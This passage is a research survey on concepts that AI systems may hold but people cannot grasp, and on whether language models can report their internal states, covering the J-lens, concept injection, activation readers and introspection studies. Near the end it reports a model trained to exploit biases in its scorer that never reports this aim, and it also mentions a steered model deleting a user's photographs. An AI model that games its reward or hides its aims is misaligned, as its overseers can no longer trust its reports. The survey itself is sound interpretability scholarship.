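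The philosopher Cameron Buckner had raised a similar possibility in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020). The patterns might be real properties of the world that people miss, or artefacts of the way networks process images. An artefact can still be informative. Lens flare comes from the camera, but viewers can use it to work out roughly where the sun was. If the patterns are like this, people may need an explanation of how they arise more than a new concept of cats.

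There is also evidence that people can recognize some of what networks pick up. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, showed people 48 strange images that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, and asked them to guess which of two labels the network had chosen. People picked the right one 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. But they had only two labels to choose from, and most of the images were bold patterns, such as stripes that a network labelled as a baseball. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?*, found much weaker agreement between people and networks, and it depended heavily on the choice of images and alternative labels.

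In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues used alterations closer to those of Ilyas and colleagues. They showed people two versions of a photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, though neither showed one. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The effect was small, but it suggests that human vision registers some of the same information as machine vision without people being aware of it.

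These patterns may be out of reach only because they are too faint for people to see. A computer can subtract the original photograph from the altered one and amplify the difference until it is visible. Ilyas and colleagues trained a second network on the patterns but did not train people. In a fair test, volunteers would practise for weeks on amplified patterns with the correct labels, then try to label new ones. They might improve, as radiologists do with X-rays, or they might still do as badly as novices.

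A partial description may also be possible. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed all but the finest detail from photographs. The resulting images looked almost blank to people, but a network still classified some of them correctly. A description such as "fine detail that goes with cats" is too vague to classify images with, but researchers can use it to decide where to look.

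### What failed teaching can show

If the volunteers were still guessing after a year of practice, the patterns might be beyond human understanding, or the course might have been bad. The scores alone would look the same in both cases.

Repeated failure does count for something. Say that a concept has a 10% chance of being out of reach before anyone tries to teach it, and that a course in a teachable concept of this difficulty fails 70% of the time. If the outcomes of different courses are independent, the odds that the concept is out of reach after n failures are

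(0.1 / 0.9) × (1 / 0.7)ⁿ.

The probability rises to 40% after five failures and 80% after ten. But real courses are rarely independent. If all ten used the same kind of pictures and the same half-hour sessions, the last nine failures would add much less evidence than the formula implies. The 10% and 70% figures are also made up, and nobody knows the real ones.

Failure to learn a concept would be better evidence that it lies beyond human understanding if the same teachers and methods had succeeded with concepts that seemed equally complex, because the failure would be harder to blame on the teaching. Accuracy that stayed at chance would also be stronger evidence than accuracy that was still rising slowly when funding ran out. When researchers know the rule, they should give people its definition as well as examples, since people learning parity could look at labelled images for years without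 guessing what to count.

Even then, a better course might still succeed. McGinn admits that the long failure to explain consciousness is suggestive but "scarcely conclusive", so he adds an argument about how people form concepts. A claim that a particular machine concept is beyond human understanding would need a similar argument, based on a theory of human learning that predicted the failure in advance and had correctly predicted other failures and successes. No theory of learning is yet detailed enough to make such predictions.

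### One person and a community

A group of people could understand a concept that no single member fully understands. No one person knows enough about metallurgy, electronics and engines to build a passenger jet from raw materials, but the people who design and make jets collectively do. Similarly, one specialist might recognise part of a pattern and another the rest, and together they could sort new cases that neither could sort alone.

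A group can overcome limits of time and memory more easily than one person can, because its members can divide up a long calculation, check it and pass it on to the next generation. They can also build instruments to overcome the limits of the senses. It is less clear whether a group can overcome an inability to form a concept, since a thousand honeybees understand the Greek economy no better than one does. But people teach each other new ways of thinking, and students now learn ideas that once took a genius to discover. The fourth grade of inexpressibility should therefore be a claim about what a community could learn over a long period.

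Whether a machine concept is beyond human understanding depends partly on which instruments people may use. If the network itself counts as an instrument, anyone can sort new cases exactly as it does by reading its answers, so no machine concept is out of reach. If no instruments are allowed, even ultraviolet light counts as beyond human understanding. A sensible rule is to allow tools that help people examine a case, such as a microscope or an amplified image, and exclude tools that give them the network's answer. Some tools fall in between, such as the pictures of a network's decisions that Delavari and colleagues used as hints about the retina.

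## How a language model turns an internal state into a report

The grandmasters could see AlphaZero's preferred moves, but AlphaZero couldn't explain them. Researchers can at least ask a language model what it is doing. The answer is a self-report, a statement in words of what the model represents or is doing. A self-report is informative only if the model has access to the concept it is asked about, meaning that the concept's internal representation is available to the processes that produce the answer.

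People use many concepts without this kind of access. English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", but many have never noticed that they put size before colour, even though they know both words. Experiments from 2026 suggest that language models also use concepts that they have words for but are not in a position to report.

### The Jacobian lens

Each layer of a language model adds to a token's activation and passes the result on. After the last layer, a fixed grid of numbers, the unembedding matrix W_U, converts the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

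The simplest way to read a middle layer is to apply W_U there too, as if the remaining layers changed nothing. Researchers call this the logit lens. It works fairly well in late layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones, because later layers also change how activations encode information.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, correct for this change. Let h_ℓ,t be the activation at layer ℓ for token t, and let h_final,t′ be the activation at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The correction is the matrix

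J_ℓ = 𝔼 [ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ].

The derivative is a grid that shows how a tiny change in each number at layer ℓ affects each number at the end. 𝔼 is the average over 1,000 prompts, the tokens t in them, and all tokens t′ from t onwards. Averaging keeps the activation's general tendency to make the model say a word, which a grid from a single prompt would mix with how the model used the concept in that particular text.

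The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies this matrix before the unembedding:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) ),

where norm rescales the numbers as the model itself does before its output. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

*J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the method, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, although the word isn't in the prompt.

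### From the lens to the J-space

Each token has its own direction at each layer, given by one row of W_U J_ℓ, which Gurnee and colleagues call its J-lens vector. A vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so with enough J-lens vectors one could build almost any activation, in many different ways. The J-space therefore allows only a few of them at a time:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k + r, with every a ≥ 0 and k usually no more than 25.

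The J-space component of the activation is the sum of the v terms that comes closest to h, and r is the remainder. The limit is 25 because, for a typical activation in the middle layers, adding another J-lens vector after about the first 25 improved the fit no more than adding a random direction would.

The same activations carry both the J-space component and a much larger remainder, so the J-space isn't a separate part of the network, despite its name. Beyond what random directions would explain, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The component contains little of interest in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly reflects the next token.

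The J-space also has room for only a few unrelated concepts. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were among the lens's top 25 tokens at any one time. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few words, including members Claude hadn't read yet.

### Swapping one concept for another

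Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one of them, they told it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" stood out in the J-lens, and the model answered "Soccer". They then exchanged soccer for rugby inside the model. If V holds the J-lens vectors for the two words, and c holds the activation's two coordinates along them, the new activation is

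h_new = h + V( σ(c) − c ),

where σ swaps the two coordinates. Everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same. After this change, the model answered "Rugby".

That result is less surprising given that the method picks J-lens vectors for their effect on what the model says. A fairer test needs a representation of the concept that doesn't come from the lens. To get one, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about a concept, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split this concept vector into its J-space component, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

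They then repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same size. Swapping along the J-space component put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Swapping the J-lens vectors succeeded in 88% of trials. So most of the model's representation of a concept like soccer contributes very little to whether the model can name that concept.

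Even the remainder's 5% success rate may have come through the J-space, because later layers could pick up the concept from the remainder and write it back into the J-space. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues clamped the concept's J-lens coordinates to their values from a run without the swap, and the success rate fell to zero. But they clamped every layer, and in the last few layers a word's J-lens vector is close to the direction that sets the word's output score. The clamp may therefore have stopped the model from saying the word by any route.

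Another experiment avoids this problem because the concept being swapped is not the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 prompts that needed an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the J-space component of the middle concept changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and this fell to 6% when the researchers clamped the middle concept's J-space coordinates.

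That clamp left the model free to say the new answer, so the drop from 28% to 6% is better evidence that the J-space matters. The drop also means that the model uses the contents of the J-space to work out other things, rather than only storing words there before it outputs them.

### Injected thoughts

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether Claude could report a concept they had added to its activations. According to *J-Space*, they told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half of trials. They asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model processed this question, they added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" at every token.

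The model named the injected concept in most trials across a set of 100 concepts. It didn't say the word elsewhere in its answer, so the added vector made the concept available to report without forcing the model to say it. Injecting only the J-space component of an ordinary concept vector worked nearly as well, but the rest of the vector rarely produced a report, even at several times the strength.

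To name the concept, the model had to move information from the question to the answer, which is done by components called attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that copy J-lens vectors strongly and accurately, and switched off the best 1% in the middle layers. The model then reported the injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers didn't lower the rate. In ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's first choice of next token at only 5% of positions. These heads therefore probably help carry information from the activation to the report.

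The evidence that the model noticed an injection is weaker. When the researchers injected nothing but started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was processing the question, so the report accurately named something in the J-space even though nothing had been injected. To test detection, researchers also have to measure how often the model claims to notice an injected thought when there is none. Gong and colleagues add that results in related introspection tests depend on the wording of the prompt and the details of the injection.

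Concepts can also enter the J-space on instruction. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out an unrelated sentence about a crooked painting. "Orange" ranked first in the J-lens output partway through the word "crookedly". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, and then "seven" a few layers later.

### Using a concept without reporting it

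One experiment separates use from access especially clearly. Claude read a short passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When the question before the passage asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" was among the lens's top ten tokens anywhere in the passage. When the question asked for the next word's part of speech, Claude answered "adjective", and words for adjectives appeared in the lens's output at three places.

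Whether this concept entered the J-space depended on the question. A lack of words can't explain its absence the first time, because English has an ordinary name for it and the model used that name correctly when asked.

The model may not have used the concept of an adjective to predict "unacceptable". It could have relied on many narrower patterns about which words follow which. The length of a line of text is a better example, because earlier research found that language models represent it internally. They need it to put line breaks in the right place.

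Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude text with lines of forty-odd characters and set it three tasks. For each task, they also replaced any number in the forties in the J-space with one in the sixties. The table also includes results from a similar experiment with a Spanish passage, in which they replaced "Spanish" with "French".

| Text | Task | Is the word in the J-space? | Effect of replacing it |
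|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of equal width | Continue the text | No | Line breaks stay where they were |
| Lines of equal width | Give the length of a line | Yes | "46" becomes "65" |
| Lines of equal width | Give the first letter of the length | Yes | "F" becomes "S" |
| Spanish passage | Continue the text | Yes | The model still writes Spanish |
| Spanish passage | Name the language | Yes | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
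| Spanish passage | Name an author in the language | Yes | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |

The pattern held across eleven passages for line length and eight for language. In the Spanish experiment, the word was in the J-space even when the model only had to continue the text, but changing it made no difference to that task. A concept can therefore be available for a report without the model relying on it for its current task. The Spanish experiment is less decisive than the line-length one because the researchers made the swap only in the question, so the model may have picked up the language directly from the passage. In the line-length experiment, they made the change at every token.

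Gurnee and colleagues found similar results in a broader test, in which they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its score on questions with an unspoken middle step fell almost to zero. Its performance on mathematical word problems dropped much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Writing down a middle step probably gives the model another way to keep it available.

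Anthropic published the work alongside three invited responses, which appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the adjective result to human conscious access, in which a person becomes able to talk about information that their brain was using automatically. Gurnee and colleagues make the same comparison but take no position on whether the model has experiences.

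Dehaene and Naccache also point out that both people and models give wrong accounts of how they do things. Earlier research from Anthropic found that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it used. A fluent self-report is poor evidence that a model has access to the steps it took, because a model without that access can still describe the method people learn at school, which appears often in its training text.

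### What the J-lens misses

The most serious limitation of the J-lens is that it is tied to single tokens, which affects numbers as well as phrases like "black hole". In his response, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives the example of the number 22. Many models split it into two tokens, one for each digit, but they probably have a single direction for the number itself, and the J-lens has no vector for that direction.

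In another of the responses, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors suggest that the J-space may only approximate the set of concepts a model can really access. That set might include one representation for sheepdogs, and separate ones for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to. The J-space has none of these, but it has separate vectors for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien". Counting active J-lens vectors is therefore an unreliable way to count concepts.

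A list of tokens also leaves out how concepts relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might come from a text about how many legs a spider has, or from one about eight spiders. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a model may organise its concepts in ways that a list can't show.

Sometimes they couldn't make sense of the list, and they don't know whether such lists reflect noise from the averaging, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. This matters for anyone looking for concepts that people don't have, because such a concept might well produce an unintelligible list, but so would a fault in the method.

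Swaps also fail quite often. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes four questions about France's capital, language, continent and currency. After the same swap of "France" for "China", Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan", which suggests that all four answers drew on one shared representation. But in the full set of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer came first in only 76, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts whose J-lens vectors were already weak before the swap. In those cases, the model may not have used the J-space, or it may have represented the concept in a direction that no single token matches.

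Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company, so the main effect isn't specific to Claude. He still expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there. Butlin and his co-authors find strong evidence that models can access some representations and not others, but they aren't convinced that the accessible ones form a single system. Different concepts might become reportable through unrelated mechanisms and have little in common beyond their effect on later words. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what puts a concept into the J-space, so the first part of the path from activation to report remains unexplained.

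### Reading concepts that take several words

Gong and colleagues call their method for finding phrases such as "black hole" Concept Lens. Once the model has proposed candidate phrases, the method needs a direction for each. Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" wouldn't work, because "hole black" would have the same sum.

The method instead uses a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember the phrase and then continues with an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." The activations for that sentence still carry traces of the phrase. For a phrase C, the direction is

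v_C = Σ α_t ( h_t(C) − μ_t ),

where h_t(C) is the activation at token t of the sentence about Paris, μ_t is the background level at that token, and the weights α_t add up to 1. Concept Lens ranks phrases by how closely their directions match the activation under study, after passing both through the underlying lens:

score(C) ∝ cos( norm(J_ℓ v_C), norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) ).

The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

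Concept Lens was tested on sentences about unnamed concepts such as black holes. On average over five models, it ranked the right phrase in its top ten 36.6% of the time with J-lens and 54.5% with R-lens, a variant that reads early layers better. An alternative with a fixed list of 38,400 concepts reached 21.7%, partly because its list included only about a quarter of the right phrases. Most of Concept Lens's failures came from not proposing the right phrase, since it scored above 80% with every model when that phrase was among its candidates.

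These scores assume that the model represents "black hole" before it reaches "event horizon". If it goes straight from the description to the answer, not finding "black hole" is the correct result. Gong and colleagues therefore ran another test in which they knew the right direction in advance. They took 500 single-token words, split each into two pieces, such as "air" and "port", and derived a direction from the pieces. In 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, that direction was closer to the original word's J-lens vector than to any of the other 499.

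Concept Lens might also just pick phrases that suit the text, since the model generates them from that text. Gong and colleagues tested this by keeping the list of phrases fixed and changing only the activation. The ranking shifted towards the phrase that belonged with the new activation. Matching phrases to the activation also worked better than ranking them by how likely the model was to write them. Both results are evidence that the method gets information from the activation that it couldn't get from a plausible guess.

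One example shows a concept that a model represented but left out of its answer. Llama-3.1-8B received two versions of a puzzle about people's ages, one of which contradicted itself. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times. Concept Lens ranked "contradiction between the statements" highly for the contradictory version and favoured "youngest person" for the consistent one. The model had apparently registered the contradiction, but a user could not tell that from its answer.

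### Readers that write descriptions

Other methods produce whole sentences about an activation. Patchscopes and SelfIE insert it into a new prompt and have a language model describe it. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. One part of a natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that make the rebuilt activation close to the original.

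These descriptions are not self-reports, even when the reader is a copy of the model that produced the activation. A self-report can draw only on what the model has access to while it answers, whereas a reader receives the activation directly. The reader could in principle describe the length of a line even if the model was just continuing the text and the length was not in the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues accept that such readers can express phrases and relationships that the J-lens can't, but they warn that the descriptions may not reflect the activation. Gong and colleagues cite research on Patchscopes in which familiar word associations overrode the information in the activation. For example, a reader given an activation from a story about a blue banana might call the banana yellow. Training a reader also takes a lot of computing time. Gong and colleagues estimate that Oracle Lens,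 which trains extra models to propose concepts and reconstruct them, takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on a high-end processor for a single layer. Starting from an existing lens, they set up Concept Lens for all 52 layers they read in the same model in about six minutes.

Natural language autoencoders have some protection against made-up descriptions, because a description unrelated to the activation would be useless for rebuilding it. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every part of the description is right. Suppose the description is "a complaint about a late parcel by someone who is lying". The words about the parcel might be enough to rebuild most of the activation, and the reader might have added "who is lying" because complaints in its training data were often dishonest.

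A correct description of an activation may still be a guess. An activation carries a lot of information about the preceding text, so a reader can recover the topic and infer the rest. Researchers can estimate how much this matters by giving a similar language model the text without the activation and asking it the same questions. If that model scores just as well, the reader's score isn't evidence that it found anything in the activation beyond the text.

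Changing the activation is a more direct test. If a reader outputs 46 as the number of characters in a line, it may have read the model's own representation of the length, or it may have reconstructed the line and counted. Researchers could change only the part of the activation that represents length, so that it represents 65, and run the reader again. If the output is still 46, the reader is probably counting.

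## Which grades stop a model from reporting a concept

A model that has access to a concept can still fail to report it, because it may not find the words or because its words may teach the hearer nothing. A successful report has to meet three conditions:

1. Access: the concept's representation is available to the processes that produce the answer.
2. Words: the model finds something to say that expresses the concept.
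3. Uptake: the hearer comes to sort new cases as the model does, because of what the model said.

The four grades bear directly on words and uptake, but not on access, which depends on how the model works inside.

### Ordinary concepts that models fail to report

Access can fail even when everyone knows a word for the concept. Earlier researchers had found a direction in the activations of open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other sensations. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added this direction to several models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The models could answer pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing.

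Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials, although the pain direction affected its choices. When it had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16% to 29% with the sadness direction. A simple classifier could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly from the activations just before the report, so the activations contained information that the model didn't report. Two smaller models did report the added state on every new task after Ferrara fine-tuned them to do so.

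"Pain" may be the wrong name for this direction. When Ferrara used it on prompts ending in "I feel:", it produced words like "guilty" and "worthless", but never a word for physical pain. A wrong name doesn't explain why the models usually answered that nothing had changed, though, because English also has words for guilt, and the models also failed to report the state when they could describe it freely.

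Finding the word may also fail on its own, as when a person knows what a tool is for but can't recall its name. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, gave three small models descriptions of 200 objects and looked for cases in which a model couldn't produce the name but could match it to the right description. In all three models, the activations after a description carried information about the name, though one of the three methods for detecting it stayed near chance. In one model, the activations were about as consistent between a description and its paraphrase when naming failed as when it succeeded, but the results of this comparison for the other two models were fragile or inconclusive. A model could plausibly have a concept and miss its name, but this study is weak evidence for it.

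### What a model says about its new word

Training a new token on examples gives a model a concept without giving it a definition. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-IT what its new tokens meant, and called its answers self-verbalizations. They asked it for synonyms and also asked twelve questions, such as what the token's responses were like and what instruction would cause its behaviour. They wrote the first few words of each reply themselves so that Gemma would address the question.

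A fluent synonym or description could still be made up, so they checked each one with a method called plug-in evaluation. They replaced the token in the prompt with the synonym or description and measured how much of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training answers this closed.

| Concept | New token | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% ("voluminous") |
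| Short text | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% ("identical") |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% ("statement") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% ("single") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% ("nonfunctional") |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% ("tiny") |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the tokens, but they were the joint work of Gemma and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemma's answers to the twelve questions were uneven. For the wrong-answer token, one answer mentioned truncated sentences and missing words, another described a friendly and helpful tone, and a third described a philosophical chatbot named Zenith. Gemini read all twelve, along with Gemma's answers to nearly identical questions without the token, and condensed them into one instruction, so the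 83% is a score for both models together.

Gemini could also pick up on patterns in Gemma's writing that Gemma's own descriptions left out. Gemma's answers about the "like" token were full of the word "like", yet it described them as "a focus on individual elements". Gemini's instruction recommended fillers such as "like", which Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect it got from the way Gemma wrote. The instruction still closed only 32% of the gap. The phrase "uses the word 'like' a lot" would have described the behaviour, so Gemma more likely lacked access to what it was doing than lacked words for it.

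A high score doesn't guarantee a good description either. Gemini's instruction for wrong answers recommended random words, unfinished sentences and spelling mistakes. It closed 127% of the gap because the judge rated the resulting answers as even more wrong than the training answers. But the training answers were generated by asking for answers that were factually wrong or fatally flawed. Someone who learned the concept from Gemini's instruction would look for gibberish and might miss fluent answers that are false. Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description produces the behaviour, whereas uptake requires a hearer to be able to use the description to sort new cases. Researchers could test uptake by giving people the description and asking them which of a hundred unfamiliar answers came from the token.

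The experiment is evidence that a model can sometimes turn examples into a description. But people had already defined all seven concepts, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could do this for a concept people lack.

### Words that work only on machines

In an early experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a token on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms for it. The reply included "no", "lack" and "absence", along with a made-up etymology in which the token was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though "lack" had looked like a mistake. The same request cut the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4.

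They call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect a machine's behaviour as the token does, though people see no link in meaning. Hewitt, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, even considers "lack" a better description of the token than "single-sentence", since asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone. On length alone, "statement" did better, averaging 7.0 sentences. Asking for "a record answer" left the average at 42.8, so the effect of "lack" isn't just a reaction to an odd request.

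The researchers themselves judged that people would see no link, but some people might guess that a "lack" answer leaves most things out. Google made both Gemma and Gemini, so the effect on Gemini is only limited evidence that other machines would understand the word the same way.

Many of the synonyms in the later experiments may reflect the word a token started from more than what it learned. The tokens for "like", flattery, refusal and wrong answers started from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for them included "solitary", "unique", "unit" and "small". The token for short text started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Asking for "an accurate answer" closed 27% of the gap.

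That can't be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues initialized their new tokens from "general", and Mistral 7B produced "brief" and "succinct" for the short-answer token and "childlike" and "simple" for the token for answers aimed at schoolchildren. But when they asked it to describe the schoolchildren token, it also produced "Poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. They suspect that this word was a failed attempt to output the new token.

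Another machine can use a machine-only synonym, but a person can't learn from it what the token does. "One sentence" would have described the concept behind "lack" well, so the concept's grade wasn't the problem. People can fail to understand a report just because the model chose the wrong word for an ordinary concept.

### Gemini's probable answers and Gemma's good ones

Two experiments came closer to a concept of the machine's own. One used a token called "likely" for answers to which Gemini assigns higher probability, and the token worked much better than examples in the prompt. This looks like a concept that a model can learn but people would struggle to describe.

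But Gemma also learned a token for short answers in the same experiment, and 72% of the answers it gave with that token were more probable under Gemini, compared with 67% for the "likely" token. With the "likely" token, 63% of the answers were short. Much of what Gemma learned for that token may have been to keep its answers short.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues reject this explanation because only 4% of Gemma's answers were short when they asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers. Only 24% of those answers were more probable under Gemini, but Gemma achieved just 11% with examples, so the token probably conveyed something besides length, though perhaps not much. The concept was also Gemini's, so even a perfect description from Gemma would have been a report about another model.

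The other experiment used good_M, the token that Hewitt and colleagues trained on Gemma's ratings of its own answers. Gemma's average rating was 3.8 for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for "extremely *not* good" ones. These averages came from only 50 answers for each request, and Gemma strongly tended to give a 4.

Gemma's low ratings for refusals could explain this difference, since a request for a "not good" answer could make it refuse. If it rated ordinary answers 3.8 and refusals 2, for example, the average would fall to 3.2 when a third of the answers were refusals. The experiment would then have shown only that Gemma rates refusals poorly, which is easy to say in English, even though Gemma's notion of a good answer might be unusual in many ways.

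Both experiments measured whether Gemma could follow the token. The plug-in tests covered only the seven simpler concepts, so they provide no evidence about whether Gemma could have described either of these two.

### Which part of the report each grade blocks

One could propose that an unnamed concept blocks only one-word reports, and that a describable concept blocks only short ones. A teachable concept would block every description, but the model could still demonstrate it with examples. An out-of-reach concept would block uptake, whatever the model said. The table compares this proposal with the three conditions and marks which parts rest on argument and which on measurement.

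| Grade | Access | Words | Uptake by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unnamed concept | Can fail (argued) | No existing word, but a phrase or a coined word will do (argued) | A case or two is enough (argued) |
| 2. Describable concept | Can fail (measured) | A longer description will do, if the model finds it (measured with machines as hearers) | The description is enough (argued) |
| 3. Teachable concept | Can fail (argued) | No description will do, but the model can give examples (argued) | Practice is enough (measured with AlphaZero's concepts, but without a comparison group) |
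| 4. Out-of-reach concept | Can fail (argued) | Perhaps words that work on other machines (argued) | Fails (by definition) |

The proposal is slightly too strict about unnamed concepts. A model could coin the word "flonk", introduce it with two examples of messages that carry on after a goodbye, and then use it as a one-word report. An unnamed concept therefore blocks a one-word report only if the model has to use an existing word.

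The proposal is too optimistic about describable concepts, because the grade guarantees only that a description exists, and the model still has to find it. Gemma's account of its "like" token failed even though a six-word description would have been enough.

Demonstration is an alternative for teachable concepts, and it doesn't require access. A chick sexer who can't explain the skill can hand a trainee two trays of sorted chicks. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's lines in the same way. But such examples are not a self-report, because the model makes no statement about what it represents. The learner has to work out what the examples have in common, and needs counterexamples to rule out other concepts that fit.

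How much a demonstration teaches also depends on the learner. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues put ten examples of a concept in a prompt, each with an accepted and a rejected answer. Across five concepts, this closed 46% of the gap for Gemma and 96% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The difference was largest for frequent use of "like", at 13% and 140%. If two language models can differ this much on such a simple concept, people probably differ too, so a demonstration that fails with one person may still work with another.

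People could still understand part of a report about an out-of-reach concept. A model might report that it relied on a pattern it couldn't explain, and that images with this pattern usually show cats. A person could understand this, and even check it against labelled photographs, without learning to recognise the pattern.

A model can fail to access a concept at any grade, but it may fail more often for concepts without words. If concepts become reportable through their links to words, as the J-space results suggest, a model might rarely be able to report a concept with few such links. Hewitt similarly asks whether self-verbalization is less likely for tasks less closely tied to particular words, and doesn't know the answer. The J-lens can't settle the question because it is limited to one-token names.

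### Describing trained behaviour

Behaviours that researchers train into a model are a good test of access, because the researchers know the right answer and can state it in a sentence, such as "The model introduces errors only when someone asks it to fix spelling." *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned many models to have known behaviours, then asked them about anything unusual they did. Qwen3 models of three sizes gave a correct description less than 10% of the time.

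An introspection adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained to make a fine-tuned model describe its behaviour. With one added, the rate for behaviours absent from the adapter's training rose to 37.7% in the smallest model and 77.3% in the largest. Missing vocabulary therefore can't explain the original failure to report. But the adapter changes the model and may have built the missing connection, so its success doesn't show that the unaided model had access and merely failed to use it.

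The adapter was less successful with a model that other researchers had trained to exploit dozens of biases in the system that scored its answers. The model reported 2 of 52 such behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never reported its overall aim of getting a higher score, although that aim is easy to put into words. The adapter may have failed to detect the aim, or the model may have learned many separate habits without representing what they had in common.

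In the latter case, the model would have had nothing to access. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) suggests a similar explanation for its results. Models predicted how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and these predictions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour in different situations. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same model about AI agents in general did just as well, at 0.28. Blandfort and Pawar think a rate across many situations exists only in how the model's parameters respond to one situation after another, and isn't represented in any single run.

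This could explain why research on narrower questions has had better results. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models can learn to predict properties of their own hypothetical behaviour better than other models trained on the same data. A model might predict how it would answer one prompt by partly working through the answer, but that wouldn't help it estimate a rate across hundreds of prompts. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work by Plunkett and colleagues in which fine-tuned models could report how much weight different attributes carried in their decisions. These weights have no everyday names, so a missing name doesn't always prevent a report.

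The ability also seems patchy. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) induced accurate self-description with a very small adapter, but found that models represented it separately for different tasks. A model that describes one of its habits correctly may therefore be unable to describe another that is just as easy to put into words.

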